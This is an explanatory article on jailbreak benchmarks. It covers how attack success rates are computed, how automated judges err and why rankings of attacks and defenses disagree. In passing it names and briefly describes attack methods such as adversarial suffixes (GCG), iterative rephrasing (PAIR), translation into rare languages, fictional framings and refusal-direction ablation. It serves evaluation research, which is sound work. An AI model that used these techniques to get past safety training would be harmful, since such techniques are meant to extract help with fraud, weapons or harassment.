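# Why jailbreak benchmarks disagree about which attacks and defenses work best

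## How a jailbreak benchmark produces a ranking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Companies that run chatbots train their models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, weapons and harassment. Since 2022, researchers have published dozens of methods, called attacks, for getting that help anyway. Some attacks are handwritten templates with a slot for any request. Others are programs that translate the request into a less common language, have a second language model rephrase it until a version works, or search for a string of characters that makes a refusal less likely when added to the end of the request.

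A defense is a training method, filter or wrapper meant to make attacks fail more often. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defenses, which change the model itself (through further safety training, for instance), from system-level defenses, which add something around an unchanged model, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs.

Papers about attacks and defenses usually claim that a new attack gets through more often than older ones, or that a new defense stops more attacks. To support the claim, researchers need a benchmark. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses "benchmark" to mean a set of forbidden requests and a method for scoring the answers.

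### One request from start to finish

The procedure is easier to follow with a harmless request. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats baking a cake as the "benign twin" of building a bomb, since a useful answer to either question has to name materials and steps. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot never to explain how to bake a cake.

Researchers test every attack on the same fixed list of requests, called the behavior set. One entry reads "Explain how to bake a sponge cake", and the chatbot refuses it when a user types it directly. An attack turns the entry into a different prompt, perhaps a story in which a retired baker talks an apprentice through her morning. That prompt goes to the target model, which is the chatbot together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its sampling settings and any defense under test. The model responds, "Sure!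 You will need flour, eggs, butter and sugar. Mix them well and bake until golden. As an AI, I cannot give full recipes."

A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model. It compares the response with the original request, not with the story about the baker, and in the simplest case returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The harness is the program that runs the attacks, collects the responses and passes them to the judge.

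The harness repeats this for every request in the behavior set. The share of requests for which the judge returned a 1 is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(a(p_i)),\, p_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is one of the $n$ requests, $a$ is the attack, $L$ is the target model and $J$ is the judge. If the baker story works on 37 requests out of 100, its ASR against this target is 37%. Without $a$, the same formula gives a baseline, the share of requests the target answers with no attack.

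The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the figure normally counts requests. An attack that tries the cake request fifty times and gets through once has met its goal, and under that way of counting the request goes down as a full success, not as one fiftieth of one. (The formula in *HarmBench* averages over the prompts that an attack generates for a single behavior. With one prompt per behavior, averaging again over behaviors gives the quantity above.)

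To rank attacks, researchers run each one on the same targets and sort by attack success rate (ASR), highest first. To rank defenses, they test each one against the same attacks and sort by ASR, lowest first. A defense that refused every request would rank first, so *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless ones.

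### What a judge counts as a success

The cake answer above is deliberately awkward because it is friendly and gives away part of the recipe, but ends in something like a refusal. Different kinds of judge score it very differently.

Keyword matching is the cheapest scoring method. The usual version counts a response as a failed attack if it contains any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases, and as a success otherwise. The cake answer contains "cannot", so it counts as a failure. Another version looks for agreeable words such as "Sure" instead, and counts the same answer as a success. Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak papers and found that most still relied on refusal keywords.

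A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further, on labeled pairs of requests and responses, to return only yes or no. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that does the same job without the extra training, by following written instructions on what counts as a jailbreak. Either might accept or reject the cake answer, depending on how its labels or instructions define a jailbreak.

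A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. In StrongREJECT, a language model marks whether the response is a refusal (1) or not (0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A response marked as a refusal therefore scores zero, whatever else it contains. If the cake answer is not marked as a refusal and gets a 2 for being specific (0.25 after rescaling) and a 4 for being convincing (0.75), its score is the average, 0.5. Souly and colleagues tried ten candidate qualities and kept these two because, in a regression, they most consistently helped to predict the researchers' own scores.

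The last kind is a checklist written for each request. *GuidedBench* has one for every entry in its behavior set, with 4.3 points on average, and scores a response by the share of points it covers. For the cake, the checklist might include at least one specific ingredient, quantities, a mixing step, an oven temperature and a baking time. The answer covers two of the five, so it scores 0.4.

Rubrics and checklists can produce scores between success and failure, so a benchmark that uses them needs a rule for counting partial scores. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compares six judges that recur in recent work, of which four return yes or no and two return a score from 0 to 1. JADES, one of the two that return a score, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and has a published cut-off of 0.25, so an answer that earns a quarter of the credit counts as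 a success. A benchmark can instead average the raw scores, as StrongREJECT and *GuidedBench* do. An "attack success rate" of 30% can then mean 30 complete answers out of 100, or 100 answers that are each about a third complete.

Automated judges disagree partly because they all make errors and partly because they define success differently. *HarmBench* counts a response as a success if it clearly attempts the harmful behavior, even if the result would not work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. *StrongREJECT* is meant to measure how much a response would help the attacker. A confident recipe that fails because one ingredient is wrong should therefore count as a success under *HarmBench* but lose points under *StrongREJECT*.

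Three benchmarks from 2024 appear throughout the literature. HarmBench has 510 behaviors in seven categories, 400 of them text and 110 involving images. Its judge is a classifier fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2 13B, except for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where a program checks the output against hashes of the original. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and its judge is Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt. StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories. Its judge is either a general-purpose model prompted with a rubric (GPT-4o-mini in the original experiments) or Gemma 2B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the prompted model's scores.

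### The choices inside the number

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix to add to the request. Two of these benchmarks ran it against the same target, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues report an ASR of 31.8%, while Chao and colleagues report 3%.

Chao's team attributes its lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. That is plausible, but an ASR also depends on choices other than the behavior set and the judge, and those differ between studies too.

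The attempt budget is the number of responses an attack may draw from the target model for each request. A one-shot figure uses a single response. A best-of-K figure counts a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds, so extra attempts can only raise the figure. JailbreakBench runs PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt, with 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds each, which allows up to 90 responses per request. A fixed-template attack may need only one. Query counts also depend on which queries are included. For an attack based on random search, Chao and colleagues report about two queries per request against the model Vicuna, excluding those used to prepare the prompt template and starting suffix.

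The target model's settings also matter. By default, JailbreakBench lets the target write up to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), while HarmBench allows 512. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change ASR by up to 30% when a keyword rule judged the responses. Other settings include the system prompt and the sampling method, though both benchmarks sample greedily, meaning the model always picks the most likely next token.

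Implementations of the same attack also differ. Two teams can both run "GCG" when one computes the suffix on the target model itself and the other computes it on an open model and transfers it. An attack may also tailor its prompt to each request or use one universal prompt for all of them. Suppose an attack consists of two templates. Template A works on the cake request and a bread request, and template B works only on a request for biscuits. The ASR is 3 out of 3 if a request counts as a success when either template works, but 2 out of 3 if the researchers report the single best template. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" for both quantities, and that no standard vocabulary separates them. They also found that many papers define their ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the accompanying code, so readers often cannot tell which version a figure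 represents.

### Comparing two rankings

To produce a ranking, researchers usually have to combine results, because they test each attack on several target models. HarmBench ranks attacks by their average ASR over all target models, but an average can hide large differences between models. In *GuidedBench*, an attack called SCAV, which alters a model's internal activations, scores 34.7% on Llama 2 7B, while AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic search, scores 16.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, SCAV scores 17.6% and AutoDAN 42.4%. AutoDAN has the higher average across the two models, 29.5% against 26.2%, but a team that had tested only Llama 2 7B would have ranked SCAV higher.

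When two evaluations rank the same list of attacks, researchers often sum up the agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of attack $i$. Take four attacks that one judge puts in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order A, C, B, D. A and D keep their ranks, while B and C each move by one, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. If the second judge had returned D, C, B, A, the sum would be 20 and $\rho$ would be −1. Note that swapping A and B also gives 0.8. A high correlation is thus compatible with a change of winner, which may be the only thing a reader cares about.

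Spearman correlation depends on order alone, and that makes it useful for separating two kinds of disagreement. Sometimes all the scores move up or down together. Sometimes the order changes. Both appear in the results that Huang and colleagues give for two attacks, PAIR and GPTFuzzer (which mutates hand-written templates), when the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, applies three different scoring methods:

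| Scoring method | GPTFuzzer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GuidedBench checklist | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| HarmBench judging prompt | 47.7% | 29.9% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 35.9% | 57.2% |

Both scores more than double when the HarmBench prompt replaces the checklist, and GPTFuzzer still leads. Both are also higher under the StrongREJECT rubric than under the checklist, but PAIR now leads by a wide margin, which is a rank reversal. Across all the attacks in the study, the scoring methods that use a language model produced broadly similar rankings. The refusal-keyword rule almost completely reversed the checklist's ranking of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals.

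A shift in the overall level of ASR doesn't affect a ranking if every attack was evaluated the same way. But it can badly distort the comparison when a paper sets its own ASR against a rival's figure copied from an earlier publication that used a different evaluation. Using the numbers in the table, an author could score PAIR at 29.9% with the HarmBench prompt and claim an improvement over a published checklist score of 20.0% for GPTFuzzer, even though neither scoring method puts PAIR ahead of GPTFuzzer.

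## When a difference in success rates supports a ranking

Suppose a paper reports that a new attack succeeds on 65% of requests and an older attack on 40%. These numbers describe one experiment, in which the judge marked more of the new attack's attempts as successful. Readers usually want to conclude that the new attack works better, including on requests that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues use statistics and measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning abstract concepts into numbers, to work out when the numbers support that conclusion.

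They start from a clinical trial with the same figures. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on standard care. Doctors want to know how the treatment would do among all the patients who might receive it. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, and the trial only estimates it. Suppose the researchers had instead followed the new treatment's patients for two years and the others for three. Two-year survival can't be lower than three-year survival in the same group, so the comparison would favor the new treatment even if it were no better than standard care. A larger trial wouldn't fix this, because the two percentages estimate different things.

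Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a published comparison. One attack had 392 responses per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the other had only one response.

Even in a fair comparison, the attack with the higher ASR may not be the better one. It may need access to the target model's weights, which most attackers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

### Defining what the rate estimates

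Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the estimand in advance, using what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- The success criterion, $s$, returns 1 if a response really is the undesirable behavior in question and 0 if it isn't. It is like an expert who applies the stated definition without ever making a mistake. Researchers can't normally consult such an expert, so they use the judge $J$ instead.
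- The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, is the population of harmful requests that the conclusion covers. The behavior set stands in for it.
- The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, specify what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

The definition also needs a rule for combining attempts. If each request gets one response, the true success probability of attack $a$ on target model $L$ is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{p \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(a(p)),\, p) = 1\,\big]$$

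This is the ASR formula with the judge replaced by the success criterion and the fixed list of requests replaced by the whole population.

A difference in ASR is good evidence about two attacks if it meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two values of $\alpha$ are worth comparing. The survival example fails this requirement, as does a comparison between one response and 392. Comparisons between types of harm often fail it too. A benchmark's fraud requests may be much harder to get past a model than its requests for adult content, in which case the two values come from tests of unequal difficulty. The comparison would make more sense if both groups of requests reflected what users actually ask for.

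The second requirement is measurement validity, which means the ASRs must accurately measure the two values of $\alpha$. A flawed behavior set or a flawed judge can make them inaccurate. For example, the same team found that many "harmful" requests in one benchmark were not harmful.

Meeting both requirements isn't enough if the success criterion is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A keyword rule would measure that perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

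Running every attack through the same harness, with the same requests, settings and judge, removes many differences between studies, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. For example, if a company trains the second version of its model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions. Valid comparisons can also use different procedures. Testing a Canadian chatbot for toxic speech in English and French requires one definition of toxic speech but a different test for each language.

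Chouldechova and colleagues apply this point to *HarmBench*, which fixes the length of responses. ASR had fallen as responses got longer, but extra text at the end of a harmful answer can hardly make it harmless, unless a closing disclaimer counts as undoing the harm. The researchers therefore suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. If they are right, fixing the length keeps the error rate steady but doesn't remove the error.

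In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), Chouldechova's team argued that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version allows comparisons that meet the two requirements. It also excludes much of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) from its argument. A team that only wants examples of failures for developers to fix doesn't need comparable rates, because one working jailbreak proves that the weakness exists, whatever share of other requests it works on.

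### How judge errors enter the score

The effect of an imperfect judge is easy to work out when each request gets one response. The judge can return a 1 in two ways. Either the attack really succeeded and the judge recognized it, or the attack failed and the judge counted it anyway. Real successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the responses, and the judge counts a fraction of them equal to its true positive rate (TPR). Failures make up the remaining $1-\alpha$, and the judge counts a fraction equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two gives

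$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get very different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
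| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge mostly misses real successes on system A, which lowers A's score, and mostly counts failures as successes on system B, which raises B's. Accuracy counts both kinds of error the same way, so readers can't detect this bias from a paper that reports only "80% agreement with human labels".

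### When the order survives

A judge can be quite bad and still rank attacks correctly. The formula rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same line for language-model judges in general. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for attacks A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

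$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_A]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_B] = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

If TPR is larger than FPR, the better attack has the higher expected score. The expected gap between the two attacks' scores is the gap between their true success rates multiplied by TPR − FPR.

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. As Lee and colleagues show, a judge with these error rates overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. An attack that really works 10% of the time would score 36% on average. That is a terrible estimate, but every other attack lies on the same line, so the expected ranking is correct. (A judge whose TPR equals its FPR would give every attack the same expected score, and one whose TPR is lower would turn the ranking upside down.)

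Chance is more likely to reverse a ranking when the gap is smaller. Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 40% and 30%, and researchers test each on 100 requests with independent outcomes. With a perfect judge, the weaker attack would score higher about 6% of the time. The judge above shrinks the expected gap from 10 percentage points to 6, which raises that chance to about 18%.

The ranking of attacks can reverse by chance. Otherwise, it can reverse only if the judge's errors differ between the attacks, or if the comparison mixes success criteria or conditions.

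The attempt budget complicates this, because a best-of-K score depends on the judge's errors per request, not per response. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes. If the errors are independent, an attack that never succeeds will score about 39.5% with 50 attempts at each request, but 1% with one attempt. So a judge with the same error rate on every response can still favor the attack with the larger budget.

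### A hypothetical reversal

The following numbers are invented. Attack A really succeeds 40% of the time and attack B 30%. The judge catches 90% of real successes for both. It wrongly counts only 5% of A's failures but 35% of B's. Out of 1,000 responses to each attack, the expected counts are:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 400 | 300 |
| Real successes counted by the judge | 360 | 270 |
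| Failures | 600 | 700 |
| Failures counted by the judge | 30 | 245 |
| Expected ASR | 39.0% | 51.5% |

B, the worse attack, leads A by 12.5 points. The judge's false positive rate for B is 35%, but with everything else unchanged, B would overtake A once the judge counted more than about 17% of B's failures as successes. Testing more requests would only make the wrong order look more certain.

There are good reasons to expect errors to differ like this. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks built on strings of nonsense characters may produce more incoherent responses, which common judges tend to mistake for harmful answers. They also cite a 2024 study in which two judges often marked one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error on other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels and found that accuracy varied with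 both the attack and the target model. One top-scoring attack fell to last place after a correction for the judge's precision.

Uneven judge errors are sometimes only one of several possible explanations for a difference in success rates. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same requests with and without attacks. Three of the models were judged to give fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized and refused the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge's behavior may explain the result. They found that language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. If judges make this error more often on responses to the plain requests, an attack can appear to make a model safer.

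If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can run the formula backwards. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Correcting with each attack's own error rates recovers the true success rates, changing A's from 39.0% to 40% and B's from 51.5% to 30%. But researchers often validate a judge once, on a mixed set of responses, which gives them a single pair of error rates. In the invented example, pooling the failures of both attacks gives an FPR of about 21%. Applying that figure to both attacks gives corrected success rates of 26% for A and 44% for B. This widens B's false lead from 12.5 points to 18, making the wrong ranking look more secure.

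Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured an error of this kind outside jailbreaking. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This happened because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened the apparent deficit to 33 points.

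Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval, roughly −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma, so small errors in the estimated rates were greatly magnified. PPI++, which combines human labels for each model with the judge's verdicts, recovered the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points. Correction is worth trying, but it needs human labels for each system being compared and can't make up for a judge that barely separates success from failure.

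Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each attack and each target model. They note that jailbreak studies rarely break it down even by target model alone.

### Judge errors and different definitions

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are defined relative to a success criterion, so changing the criterion changes the error rates for the same verdicts. This makes it easy to confuse a judge that makes mistakes with one that correctly applies a different definition of success.

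The judges that Mu compares differ in this way. JailbreakRadar accepts responses that are incomplete or set in fiction, provided they add something relevant to the request. JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. Suppose one attack gets a partial answer to 60 requests out of 100 and nothing on the rest, while another gets a complete answer to 40. Even if both judges apply their definitions perfectly, the lenient one ranks the first attack higher, 60% to 40%, and the strict one ranks the second higher, 40% to 0%.

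Even with human labels, researchers have to choose what counts as a success. One of Mu's two labeled datasets sorts responses into failed, partially successful and successful, and Mu counts partial successes as successes when computing error rates. Counting them as failures would give different error rates for the same verdicts.

When two judges disagree, the disagreement alone can't show which of them is wrong, or whether either is. For example, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each and scored the responses with several judges. These included a classifier trained on human preferences between responses and the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT rubric.

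| Attack | Classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 94 of 150 | 4 of 150 |
| DeepInception (a science-fiction framing) | 0 of 150 | 56 of 150 |

Neither judge is consistently stricter than the other. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the judges may define success differently, or handle stories and translated text differently. The results may also depend on how each procedure picks a response when an attack produces several. They conclude that finding out which judgments are wrong would take independent labels for individual responses.

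For the translation attack, they read the 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, that the classifier's procedure had selected. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 must have been translations of the request. Counting these as successes is an error under any definition of success that requires an answer. They report no similar reading for DeepInception, so the difference between its scores of 0% and 37% could still come from a mistake by either judge or from a reasonable disagreement about how to score a harmful answer inside a story.

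## Rankings by human labelers and by automated judges

Since 2024, several teams have collected human labels that can help settle such disagreements between judges. All use roughly the same method, in which people label a fixed set of responses and automated judges then score the same text. Because the attacks, targets and requests are the same for every judge, any difference between their scores comes from the judging.

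### Seventeen attacks ranked by people

Most of these studies measure how often a judge matches the human label on individual responses. In 2024, Souly and colleagues also checked whether judges rank attacks in the same order as people do. They ran 17 attacks using 60 of the StrongREJECT requests. Their targets were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral whose developers had trained away its safety behavior. They added Dolphin because few attacks worked on the other three models, and a test of judges needs to include some successful attacks.

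Five hired labelers rated 1,361 responses from 1 (least jailbroken) to 5 (fully jailbroken), stopping when the $2,500 budget ran out. The researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and used the median of the five ratings as each response's human score. The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the human scores on average and how well its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

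| Judge | Average score minus human score | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching for refusals | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| GPT-4 with a 1-to-5 harmfulness prompt | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| The judge from the PAIR attack | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

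Keyword matching ranked attacks worse than a random ordering would on average, because it tended to put the attacks that people rated lowest near the top. Souly and colleagues think this happens because attacks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. They tested this with 37 attacks in two experiments. The first used Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without an attack, so an attack that lowers its scores must have made its answers worse. The second applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that safety-trained models refused least often tended to produce the worst answers. Keyword matching doesn't penalize nonsense, so its false positive rate is highest for the attacks that damage answers most.

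The three best judges' correlations with the human ranking are too close to show which judge is best. With 17 attacks, a correlation of 0.846 means that a judge typically places an attack two or three positions away from where humans rank it. The usual approximation gives that correlation a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.94, which includes the other two judges' correlations. The fine-tuned model was also slightly less accurate on individual responses than the rubric judge it learned from, so its higher correlation may well be luck.

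These results warrant caution because Souly's team built two of the judges in the table. The study was also meant to measure how useful a response is to an attacker, which is what StrongREJECT was designed to score. The HarmBench result is reassuring, since a different team built that classifier around a different definition of success and it still reached 0.819. A bigger limitation is that the correlations cover only one target model, which is now very old.

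Keyword matching isn't always this bad. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, the suffix attack GCG, and found only 48 successes. The keyword rule missed 7 of those and wrongly counted 27 other responses as successes, for 34 errors in total, compared with 27 for the HarmBench classifier. The two models refused most of the GCG prompts, so a judge could label most responses correctly just by recognizing refusals.

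The second attack in that study, refusal-direction ablation, edits the model's internal activations to suppress refusals. All eight judges scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG, a gap too large for any plausible judge error to reverse.

Comparing the two models was much harder, because GCG succeeded about equally often on both. Its success rate was 4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3 according to the human labels, 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation filter. Only the moderation filter's difference was statistically significant after Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation filter flagged 34 failed attacks on Llama 3, and 32 of those responses were refusals, most of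 which mentioned bombs or weapons. Researchers using the classifier could therefore conclude that Llama 3 is the safer model, and those using the filter could conclude that it is less safe, even though the human labels show little difference.

### How far people agree with each other

Human labels are only useful as a reference if different people would give similar ones. Reviewers mostly agree on the final verdict of whether a response is unsafe. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses and measured an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 for this verdict. Reliability was much lower for the two questions behind the verdict, at 0.54 for whether the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gives the user practical help. After this check, a single reviewer labeled the rest of the 859 responses.

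Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Wan's team counted a response to a weapons or hacking request if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. A joke headline would fail that test, though another team might reasonably count it because the model did what the request asked. Labelers also can't check everything they read. Wan and colleagues note that someone who can program can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about a country they know nothing about.

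Many papers skip this step altogether. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 13 used any human annotation.

### Why judge accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* contains the largest of these audits, with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from five attacks on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma. To test four automated judges, the researchers selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful and half harmless for every pairing of attack and model. Random guessing would therefore be 50% accurate. On responses to requests with no attack, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 27B.

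A badly chosen cutoff didn't explain the result. The researchers also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. For JailJudge, one of the four judges, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

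Mu published very different results later the same year. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labeled responses, JADES, the judge that splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. On JailMeter-Eva, which has 330 responses, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time and StrongREJECT 93.0%.

Both sets of results can be right, because the audit labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as successes. This excluded most plain refusals and every other failed attack that StrongREJECT classified correctly. The harmless responses that remained were StrongREJECT's false positives, and balancing the set made them half of the sample. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on this sample at the same cutoff, however accurate it is elsewhere, and any judge that makes similar mistakes would score close to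 50%.

Mu's numbers show how large this effect is. On JailMeter-Eva, the accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) that Mu reports for StrongREJECT imply these counts:

| | Flagged by StrongREJECT | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 65 | 8 | 73 |
| Failed attacks | 15 | 242 | 257 |

StrongREJECT classifies 307 of the 330 responses correctly, or 93%. The audit's selection rule would keep only the 80 flagged responses, then balance them by keeping all 15 failures and 15 of the successes. StrongREJECT flagged all 30 of these and classified 15 correctly, so its accuracy would fall to 50% even though its verdicts are the same.

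The near-chance figures therefore describe the accuracy of judges on hard cases, not on everything a benchmark collects. They still matter because the attack success rate (ASR) depends on positive verdicts, and the judges in the audit could barely separate the real successes in that group from the mistakes. The two studies also used responses from different models. All the responses in JailMeter-Eva came from GPT-4o mini, while the audit included some from a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, and the audit's researchers found responses from smaller models slightly harder to judge.

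High accuracy figures can also mislead. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals, which makes it harder than JailbreakQR, but only 73 of its 330 responses are successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge scored 85.5%, but 30 of the 85 responses it counted as successes were failures.

An even clearer case comes from the Wan study, where real successes were very rare. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. It was still right about 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%. That is the same accuracy as JADES had on JailbreakQR, where Mu's figures imply that about half the responses were successes. Cohen's kappa is a better measure for a lopsided set like this, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

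$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two labelers would reach if each assigned positive and negative labels at random, at their usual rates. For the moderation filter, $p_e$ is about 0.903, so a $p_o$ of 0.923 gives a kappa of 0.21. The best judge in the study, GPT-4o with a prompt that states its criteria and asks for a yes-or-no verdict, had a kappa of 0.81.

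JailbreakQR comes from the same team as JADES, and JailMeter-Eva comes from the same team as JailMeter, another of Mu's six judges. A judge and a dataset from the same team may share assumptions about what a jailbreak is. JADES came first on both sets, including the one from the other team, so shared assumptions can't be the whole explanation. But its lead over StrongREJECT was small, at 11 responses on the first set and 7 on the second. Mu also ran the five prompted judges on one shared Qwen model, which makes the comparison of methods fairer, but the results may not hold for the judges as their makers released them.

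Human raters and automated judges also agree well in other checks on mixed samples. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 matched the consensus of human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. In all five errors, it counted a failed attack as a success.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

If single judges are unreliable on hard cases, a benchmark can use several and take a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same responses, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one judge. On hard responses where each judge is right only 45% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 43% if their errors are independent.

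The audit's evidence suggests that the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Its researchers assembled JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. They first checked whether such responses would also be hard for a judge that had played no part in choosing them, by measuring one judge's accuracy on the responses that all the others had got wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59% on the balanced data, but only 17% to 30% on the responses that all the others had got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, these accuracies would have stayed close to their overall levels.

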